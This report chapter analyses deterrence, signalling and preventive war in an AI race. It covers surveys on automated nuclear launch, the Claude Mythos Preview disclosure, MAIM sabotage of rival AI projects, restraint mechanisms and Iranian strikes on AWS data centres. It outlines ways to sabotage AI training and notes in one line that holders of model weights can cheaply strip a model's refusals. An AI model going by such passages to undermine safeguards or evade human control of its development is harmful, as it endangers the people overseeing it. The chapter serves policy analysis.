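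The first column also shows how sensitive such surveys are to wording, since ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four no-cost versions. Comparisons along a row are therefore more reliable than comparisons down a column, and the table can't establish that reducible costs are the strongest signal. The respondents were also judging an imaginary dispute from outside. In Quek's earlier games, receivers were just as likely to yield without a sunk-cost signal as with one, though the cost in those games was low.

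### Leaving the decision to a machine

The most extreme way to tie one's hands is to let a computer carry out the threat. In the islet example, this would be like making it so damaging to back down that no government could choose to. Nuclear threats are the hardest to make believable without such a measure, because a leader who fires at another nuclear power invites destruction in return. A computer does not take that consequence into account unless somebody has programmed it to.

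Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, first circulated in 2025 as *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. In the study's scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has turned on AI systems that will launch automatically if its sensors detect a NATO attack.

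In September 2023 Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to 800 members of the British public, each of whom saw one version of the threat. On average, people who saw the automated version rated the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12.3 percentage points higher. Automation also raised the share strongly opposed to defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 per cent. A second survey of about 1,060 people, in February 2024, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Respondents again found the automated threat more believable, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

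The third survey, in October 2024, covered 117 members of the British Parliament, who saw both versions in random order. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both, but their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or that they thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down. Since the MPs saw both versions, some may also have worked out what the researchers were comparing.

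Automation therefore seems to have some effect on people who believe that the machine exists and is running. In a real crisis, the threatening state would first have to convince its rival of this. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that no state is likely to share the program's source code, and that a leader could claim to have switched on a machine that was never built. They think a reasonable suspicion that the machine is real might be enough to make a rival hesitate. But the threat could still be a bluff, because a leader who would never launch can also lie about having handed the decision to a machine.

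Automation can also weaken the assurance that has to go with a threat, as Lonergan warned. Fear of a nuclear strike gives NATO a reason to hold back only if crossing Putin's line makes a strike more likely. In the first survey, automation added 12.3 points to the chance of a strike if NATO crossed the line and more than 13 points to the chance of an accidental one if it did not, so the average difference between them did not grow. Respondents may have become more willing to back down because they thought doing so would end the crisis and get the machine switched off.

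A system that launches weapons automatically could do so by mistake. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A computer programmed to fire on the same warning would have fired. If such a system had a one-in-500 chance of launching by mistake each day, the chance over a 30-day crisis would be nearly 6 per cent. Hackers could also try to trigger it, or to disable it just before an attack.

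Even the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to ensure retaliation if the leadership was killed, relied on an officer in a bunker to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automated launch and want more nuclear powers to sign a binding ban. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but a public treaty would at least constrain some governments, especially if each country also wrote it into domestic law.

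### What a high price does not prove

Costly signals are evidence that a state will fight. A neighbour deciding whether to invade also wants to know whether it will fight well. Let f be the chance it sees of the small state resisting, and w its own chance of winning if that happens. If nobody resists, it takes the island for certain, so its overall chance of success is

(1 − f) + fw.

Suppose the small state spends so much on defence that f rises from 0.5 to 1. If the neighbour thinks the defences are poor and w is 0.9, its chance of success falls only from 95 to 90 per cent. With the earlier values of 100 for the island and 40 for the cost of attacking, it still expects to gain 50 by invading. If it thinks the defences are good and w is 0.35, it expects to lose 5 by invading, so it does not attack.

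Spending is poor evidence that a defence works, because bad systems can cost as much as good ones. From 2003 the United States installed air samplers in more than 30 cities to detect biological attacks, under a programme called BioWatch that cost over a billion dollars. In 2015 government auditors reported that there was still no reliable information about what it could detect. Anyone planning an attack could tell from the budget that the government took the danger seriously, but not whether the samplers would work. Similarly, buying a hundred thousand AI chips to defend its networks would not show rivals that a government's defences work.

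To prove its competence, a state has to do something that an incompetent state could not do however much it spent, such as shooting down a difficult target while foreign officers watch. This usually reveals some of the state's capabilities to its rival.

### Showing a capability or hiding it

Suppose the small state discovers a way to blind the radars that guide its neighbour's landing craft, which cuts the neighbour's true chance of success from 60 to 35 per cent. If it keeps the method secret, the neighbour still believes its chance is 60 per cent and attacks. If it only claims to have such a method, the neighbour may suspect a bluff. A demonstration would convince the neighbour, but its engineers would start repairing the radars the next day. The demonstration would deter an attack only until they finished and the chance of success returned to 60 per cent.

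*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes the same dilemma in the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make them harder to hear. The Soviet Union did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the Americans needed years to recover part of their tracking ability. A new tank or missile, by contrast, still works after the enemy has heard about it. China concealed its new weapons for a long time, but in 2015 it paraded missiles that could reach American ships and the base on Guam (*Selective Disclosure*, War on the Rocks).

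According to Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal*, states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. Green and Long advise governments to consider both factors. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The programme was unusual and probably easy to counter, so Washington had good reason to hide it. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio messages to expose Moscow's lies about shooting down a Korean airliner. Other methods could supply similar intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow to change their procedures.

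A crisis can give a state reason to reveal a secret weapon. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three reasons for doing so: to avoid having to use force, to make a contest of nerves less risky, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

Sometimes a state can show what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the Soviet Union knew that the United States had stealth aircraft, but American intelligence fed it misleading details about them. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. This may have let Washington use the aircraft as a deterrent while keeping them effective, at least for a time.

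AI makes it harder to make a threat or promise that a rival will believe. Rivals can estimate how many chips a country has from purchases, satellite pictures of data centres and electricity use, but they cannot see its software. Even if they could, they might not know how the country plans to use it. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that civilian models are so cheap to adapt for military use that other states struggle to tell what a government intends by developing them.

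Much of what rivals learn comes from companies, which publish results to attract customers, investors and staff. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs of signalling differently from governments. Foreign officials may not distinguish between the two. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

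### Claude Mythos Preview as a signal

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that the model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Some had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic briefed the American government and gave the model to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the number of organisations at about 50, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon, Apple and Cisco among them.

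The announcement had a defensive purpose, but it also revealed a capability that an intelligence agency would probably have hidden. Anthropic showed what the model could do without releasing it, much as the United States had shown that stealth worked without explaining how. A hidden flaw is of little use to an attacker once the victim has repaired it, but a model that finds flaws can look for more. Revealing the model's ability therefore gave up less of an advantage than revealing a stockpile of flaws would have.

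The announcement was convincing partly because outsiders could check some of it. Withholding a product is a weak signal, since a company can also do it to create excitement, as some readers suspected. But Anthropic's partners could try the model, and programmers could examine the flaws it had found, such as a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. An incompetent model could not have found them. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translated early reactions from China, found few observers there who loudly doubted the company's claims.

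Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC soon noted that Chinese banks, power companies and government offices use much of the same software, but that Chinese security firms had no access to Anthropic's model or to its help with repairs. Chinese systems might therefore stay exposed for longer than those of Anthropic's partners.

In June, 360 Security Technology, a large Chinese cybersecurity firm, announced tools that it said were as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the firm described the American model as a strategic capability that China could not do without. Shen's *Mutually assured disruption* (2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". If 360's tools are as good as it says, it adapted only eleven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. But the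 firm wants to win customers and impress a national rival, so its announcement deserves the same suspicion as any other signal that is easy to fake.

Washington sent mixed signals. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* reported that the US government had cut off foreign access to Mythos in June because it judged the risk severe. The government had also banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, a ban the company was fighting in court. An analyst in Beijing could have taken the cutoff as confirmation that Mythos was a weapon and the ban as a sign that the American state did not control it.

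Beijing seems to have paid more attention to the danger. The same article, citing Bloomberg, said that Chinese officials feared the model could be used as an offensive weapon and were preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies. In September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026) noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

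The disclosure made a rival believe in an AI capability that it could not inspect, which is hard to do. There is no public evidence that it deterred any action. Nobody had told Beijing which actions would bring a response, or promised that the model would stay unused if China refrained from them. Without that threat and promise, Chinese officials had good reason to build their own version of the model and repair their software, but no particular reason to show restraint.

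## Reassuring a rival that fears being overtaken

A promise of restraint is hardest to believe when the state making it is about to become much stronger. Its rival may accept that the present leaders are sincere and still attack, because nothing will hold them or their successors to the promise once the balance of power has changed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Unlike bluffing, it cannot be solved by better information. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even between two states that know everything about each other.

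Powell's historical example is Britain before the Second World War. The British saw Hitler's aims more clearly after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, and they concluded that they would rather fight him than give him what he wanted. If uncertainty about his aims had been the only obstacle to a settlement, seeing them more clearly should have made one easier to reach.

### Why a deal that suits both sides can fail

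Suppose a declining state and a rising one divide 100 between them in each of three periods. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 per cent chance from the second period onwards, and a war costs each side 10.

Fighting now is worth 140 to the declining state (half of 300, minus 10). To prevent a war, the rising state can hand over the whole 100 today and promise more later. But by the second period, a war would be worth only 10 to the declining state (a tenth of 200, minus 10), so the rising state could offer just 10 for the rest of the game and the declining state would have no better choice. The declining state can therefore count on at most 110 from peace (100 plus 10), so it attacks. A deal that gave the declining state 145 and the rising state 155 would leave both better off than a war,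 but the rising state would not keep to it.

The figure of 110 assumes that the rising state dictates the later terms. If the declining state bargained better, it could get up to 30 in the later periods, because the rising state could secure 170 of the remaining 200 by fighting and would not accept less. The declining state's total would then be 130, which is still too little. In Powell's terms, war follows when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Here the surplus is 20 and the shift is 30, because waiting one period raises what the rising state could get by fighting from 140 to 170.

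The speed of a power shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls to 30 per cent in the second period and reaches 10 per cent only in the third. It could still get 50 by fighting in the second period, so the rising state would have to leave it that much. Together with up to 100 today, this means peace can now be worth 150 to the declining state, and the war does not happen.

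Guaranteeing the declining state a share of future gains would also prevent war. If it receives all 100 today, it needs a little over 20 in each later period to prefer peace. That is far less than an equal share, but the guarantee has to hold when the rising state is strong enough to ignore it.

Such shifts may be rare. Powell later acknowledged in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that the condition seems to require a very large change, and that a state falling behind can often compensate by spending more on its forces. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises work with Alexandre Debs on shifts that a state brings about by arming. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, it will threaten to attack, and the state, foreseeing this, will not invest. In their model, this kind of preventive war happens only when the rival is unsure what the state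 is building. AI development is an enormous investment that rivals can see only in part.

### Whether AI could shift power that far

Critics have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a few months could become a very long lead if AI could do AI research without human help, which it calls an intelligence recursion. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

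The leader could then use its AI to design weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can defeat its rivals in most ways but still has to fear their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer does. They suggest that a strategic monopoly could come from technologies such as sensors that make the ocean transparent, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops any remaining missiles. They compare a state with such an advantage to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

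Only the strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, and it is very hard to get. The attacker would have to defeat submarines at sea, mobile missiles on land and the command systems that could order a response, all at nearly the same time. Patell and Guest conclude that this would require a set of demanding technical conditions, citing among others Perry World House and RAND's collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

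If the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker can destroy each one with 99 per cent reliability, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need 99.99 per cent reliability against each, and it would still have to deal with the submarines. If a missile defence stopped nine in ten of the surviving missiles, and each launcher carried one warhead, the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed would rise to about 90 per cent. That would still leave a one-in-ten chance of losing a city, which few leaders would accept.

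This calculation assumes that the attacker must disable each launcher separately, which may overstate the defender's security. If one flaw in the command network could cut off all the launchers from their orders, the attacker would have to succeed only once. But the attacker could hardly test such an attack without revealing it, and the defender can prepare a second way to send orders.

The defender can use AI too. Edward Geist argues that AI favours deception, a point Lonergan used to counter the fear of disarming strikes. If 900 convincing decoys surround the 100 launchers, the attacker needs ten times as many weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues list the same "fog of war machine" among their possible superweapons, but a weaker state could use one to protect its ability to retaliate. The 2026 RAND report by Burdette and colleagues recommends that the American military use AI for deception,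 alongside large numbers of weapons, decentralised command and cyber resilience.

Progress may also be too gradual to produce a sudden monopoly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay from February 2026, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. This resembles the version of Powell's problem in which power shifts in two stages and peace survives. The argument is less convincing for cyberweapons, which need no factory, than for ocean sensors and missile defences, which take years to build and which rivals could watch being built.

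A secure nuclear force also partly replaces the missing guarantee. A state whose missiles would survive an attack might lose trade, influence and most conventional wars to a rival with better AI, but the rival could not safely take everything. In the example, if the state's missiles protect a little over 20 in each later period, it does not have to trust anyone's promise.

None of this helps if the rival's leaders do not believe it. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may attack to prevent a decisive advantage that was never technically possible.

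### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues think that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because it might fear that the rival would dominate it or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They expect states to do this by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, and call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

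The sabotage could escalate in five steps:

1. Spies learn about the project by reading developers' messages or breaking into their phones.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly degrade the training of a model, corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete its code.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre or its power station.
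5. The attacker widens the conflict by hitting many data centres or threatening other things the rival values.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the later steps will rarely be necessary. They regard data centres as too large and exposed to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the builders would still have to worry about hackers and disloyal staff.

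They also want governments to maintain this vulnerability deliberately, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. States would agree not to fortify their data centres and would place them far from cities in case of attack. They would also tell each other how they would respond to particular actions. Inspectors would distinguish dangerous projects from ones that run ordinary consumer services. These inspectors might themselves be AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

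#### Whether the threat deters

In classical theory, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since the rival is supposed to expect its project to fail. That may not be enough when the prize is so large. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 1,000, the project costs 50, and sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. The project's expected value is still 100 − 50 = 50, so the government goes ahead. Sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter the government, unless the saboteur also threatened further punishment.

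Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made a related objection, that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. It could push that state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection. If the state ignored every warning, its rivals would also know how determined it was. These are real benefits, but they come from slowing and exposing a project that deterrence has failed to prevent.

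#### Detecting a dangerous project

A state has to know about a project in time to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that schemes which rely on stopping a rival's project assume a level of progress that others can both detect and interrupt. (MIRI is a research institute whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international halt to advanced AI development.) In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may see too little of each other's work and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Satellite images can reveal a big data centre, but not whether it is being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

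Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that inspections would reduce the danger. They are right that the fear would exist without MAIM, but a government that has threatened to act on its suspicions may feel obliged to do so, when it could otherwise wait more easily for better evidence. Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that inspections are essential, because the threat reliably prevents war only when the rival's investment is visible.

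#### Drawing a red line

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the equivalent, arguing that disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing its successors without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months or years, and that inspections would allow an earlier line if necessary.

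Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and nobody has tested that threshold by bringing down the American power grid. The comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but AI's share of a company's research could rise from 60 to 80 to 95 per cent without anyone outside knowing, and each step would look like a small extension of the one before. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies plan a recursion, so a rival would have to make those companies abandon an existing plan, which is closer to compellence than to deterrence.

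#### Retaliating, and surviving retaliation

Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney also doubt that retaliation under MAIM would be reliable, or that a victim would know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja say this objection misunderstands the scheme. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM they threaten to attack a project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran's nuclear programme. A developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

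Secret sabotage can fail as a signal, however. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are so unpredictable that a saboteur could disguise sabotage as an ordinary fault. A developer that blames a software bug will fix the bug and carry on, unaware that it has been warned.

The comparison with Iran also leaves out how the victim might respond. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do. Mazarr argues that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so he does not find the threat of such strikes credible. Hendrycks and Khoja worry about Russia because a country with a weak AI programme might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

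The balance could also change over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr adds that a state would have a reason to hurry if it hoped to reach superintelligence first and use it to block the attack.

Any threat has to come with an assurance, and that assurance is also incomplete. If Washington stopped a project because Beijing threatened to sabotage it, Washington would want to know that Beijing had stopped as well. Hendrycks and Khoja write that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If so, a threat will not persuade them to stop without inspections or some other reason to trust one another.

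### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, or "trample" them, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They see such reassurance as in the country's own interest, because a preventive war would hurt the United States badly even if it won.

#### Two problems for any promise

The first obstacle is the "power-shift problem". A penalty that restrains the United States today may matter little once AI has made the country much richer and stronger. Suppose that an aggressive state would gain 500 units from exploiting a decisive advantage, that a restrained state would gain nothing, and that either would lose 100 in a preventive war. The restrained state would accept a loss of up to 100 to send a signal that prevented the war. The aggressive state would accept a loss of up to 600, because the signal would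 also give it time to become dominant, so it would match any signal the restrained state was willing to send.

Of the four kinds of costly signal, sunk and instalment costs cannot prove good intentions, because the sender incurs them whatever it does later. A penalty for breaking the promise could work, but in this example it would have to be at least 500. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties could be so large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments might be unable to punish a state that dominated them.

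The other obstacle is that intentions change, which is called the type-shift problem. A president committed to restraint may lose an election or change his mind when domination becomes possible. Suppose the rival would lose 200 units if it were dominated and 20 if it fought a preventive war. It will then hold back only if it sees no more than a 10 per cent chance (20/200) that the United States will turn aggressive, so even a sincere promise may not reassure it enough.

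These calculations assume that the rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 60 per cent chance that it would use it to trample others. The overall risk is 12 per cent, slightly too high for the rival to hold back. If American reassurance lowers only the last figure, from 60 to 45 per cent, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent and the rival holds back. The reassurance may not have to last for ever, because the rival may expect to catch up.

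#### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. Regular talks, like those between Washington and Beijing on AI, would let American officials renew their assurances and find out whether their counterparts believed them. The president could appoint people with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty to the posts that control secret weapons. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave.

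They would also give Congress more control. The Pentagon can currently exempt its most sensitive programmes from some reporting to Congress, and it could give up that option for weapons developed with AI. Congress could require a president to consult it before using force against another state. The requirement would need to cover short automated strikes, unlike an earlier bill that applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. Congress could also tighten the rules that let a president delay telling it about covert operations.

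All these measures make it politically harder to break a promise, but none makes it impossible. Some might even alarm a rival, which could take new rules for AI-designed superweapons, for example, as a sign that the United States expected to have some soon.

#### Guarantees that would be harder to break

Patell and Guest describe three stronger mechanisms, which they regard as speculative and politically remote.

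With an escrow, the United States would hand over something valuable that it would lose if it attacked. For example, it might keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This comes closer than a promise to the guarantee in Powell's problem, because another country would control part of the rising state's power. But the United States might grow so rich that it no longer cared about the chips, so Patell and Guest suggest adding things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also try to take the chips back by force, though it would have to surprise two targets at once.

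An "active shield" would be a weapon that could fire only in response to an attack, or that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace. The second version is easier to build because the weapon only has to detect its own location. If the weapon has to detect an attack, its owner could fake one in order to strike first, or an enemy could hide a real one to keep it from firing.

The third mechanism would automatically lock or destroy important American systems if the United States launched a first strike. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could disable a country's own defences.

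A rival would also have to check that the United States had no powerful AI outside these arrangements. Otherwise the United States could show the rival a restrained model while keeping an unrestrained one in a secret data centre. Even the model it showed might help to invent a weapon that worked without the model, or train a successor that ignored the rules. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply remove its trained refusals. Demonstrating restraint therefore requires much the same inspections as MAIM. A rival facing a moderate risk is easier to satisfy than one that is sure it will be overpowered.

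### How likely a preventive war is

Researchers disagree widely about the risk of preventive war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a 2025 article by Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak at the low end. That article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, lists preventive war among the six, and RAND summed up its message as "don't lose sleep".

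Burdette and Demelash identified the variables that push leaders towards a preventive attack in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a version of which also appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, drew the lesson that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Advisers who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may therefore encourage an attack, but if they keep quiet, leaders will be unprepared.

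Both views have some historical support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. After 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack happened.

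Nuclear weapons have since made such attacks much more dangerous for the attacker. In the three-period example, the declining state fights because its losses from the fighting would be only 10. If retaliation raised those losses above 50, it would do better to take 100 today and nothing afterwards. A deliberate preventive war between nuclear powers therefore seems unlikely unless one of them thinks its survival is at stake. A leader who would never order an invasion might still approve a cyberattack on a data centre, because sabotage is less risky. War may be more likely to start with a limited attack that the victim answers more forcefully than the attacker expected.

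Much depends on whether China feels that time is running out. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, breaks the argument for MAIM into claims, one of which is that great powers will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Mazarr wrote in February that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expected a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Claude Mythos Preview later caused alarm in Beijing, but officials publicly spoke of cyberattacks, not permanent defeat.

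Several newer proposals try to make a preventive attack less tempting without threatening one. One is *AI and Grand Strategy: The Case for Restraint*, which Lonergan and Jensen published at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in January 2026. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would back this promise with better intelligence, enough investment to keep either side from falling far behind, and above all resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient without disrupting its progress. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or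 loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

The resilience proposals conflict with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable so that no state dares to try for dominance, whereas Mazarr wants governments to disperse, conceal and harden them so that no state expects to gain by attacking. A rival that believes a decisive advantage is possible could see hardening as preparation for seizing one. But if such an advantage is as hard to get as the launcher arithmetic suggests, a state gives up little by letting its rival's data centres survive, and Mazarr's approach is safer.

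## Keeping computing and institutions working under attack

Mazarr's advice to disperse, conceal and harden data centres applies to far more than AI laboratories. Banks, tax offices and armies now rent much of their computing from a few large companies, so a rival that wants to hurt a country can attack those companies' data centres. Resilience, the ability to keep essential services and decisions going during and after an attack, is a form of deterrence by denial. If the neighbour wrecks the island's main data centre with missiles but shops still take cards the next morning and the government still gives orders, the neighbour has gained very little.

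The Strategist's *Resilient critical infrastructure is its own deterrence* (2025) argues that adversaries ask whether they can break infrastructure and also "will breaking it matter?" Microsoft, which sells the kind of cloud services the article discusses, supported the series it appeared in.

Governments can make an attack less likely to achieve its aims in several ways. Concrete, jamming and air defences reduce the chance that a strike does damage. Spare capacity lets other machines take over when some fail. Copies of data held abroad survive even if the enemy captures the whole country. Someone must also have the authority to use these measures when ministers are dead or the telephones are down. Institutions that can still make decisions also keep retaliation possible, so an attacker must expect greater losses as well as smaller gains.

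### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The same morning, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia call the attacks the first use of physical force against the public cloud, meaning data centres that rent computing to all kinds of customers.

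AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate sites that back one another up. According to Tom's Hardware, two of the UAE region's three zones went down, and one in Bahrain lost power. AWS had designed its system to survive the loss of one zone but not an attack on several at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* adds that customers were responsible for keeping their own backups farther away. The delivery and ride-hailing company Careem, two payments firms and at least three large Emirati banks reported disruption.

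AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. On 15 September, more than six months later, it announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was also effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, without waiting for the damaged buildings to be repaired.

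Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain data centre to find out how far such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence uses of Anthropic's Claude, but Kahn (2026) notes in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any of this work.

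Tasnim, another Iranian news agency, then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple around the start of April. News of another strike came a day later. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times source who said the strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. The same month, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site of Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre under construction near an air base that hosts American troops.

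The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it collapsed in July. On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main infrastructure in Bahrain, calling it the "digital eye" of the American military command for the region. BTW Media found no confirmation of the strike from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States, and Amazon's Bahrain region was already down. By 21 July Iran had named 18 American technology companies as targets, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Iran was still firing drones at Bahrain in mid-November and said it was aiming at an American radar, according to The Irish Times' *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked US base* (2026).

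### Whether the strikes frightened investors

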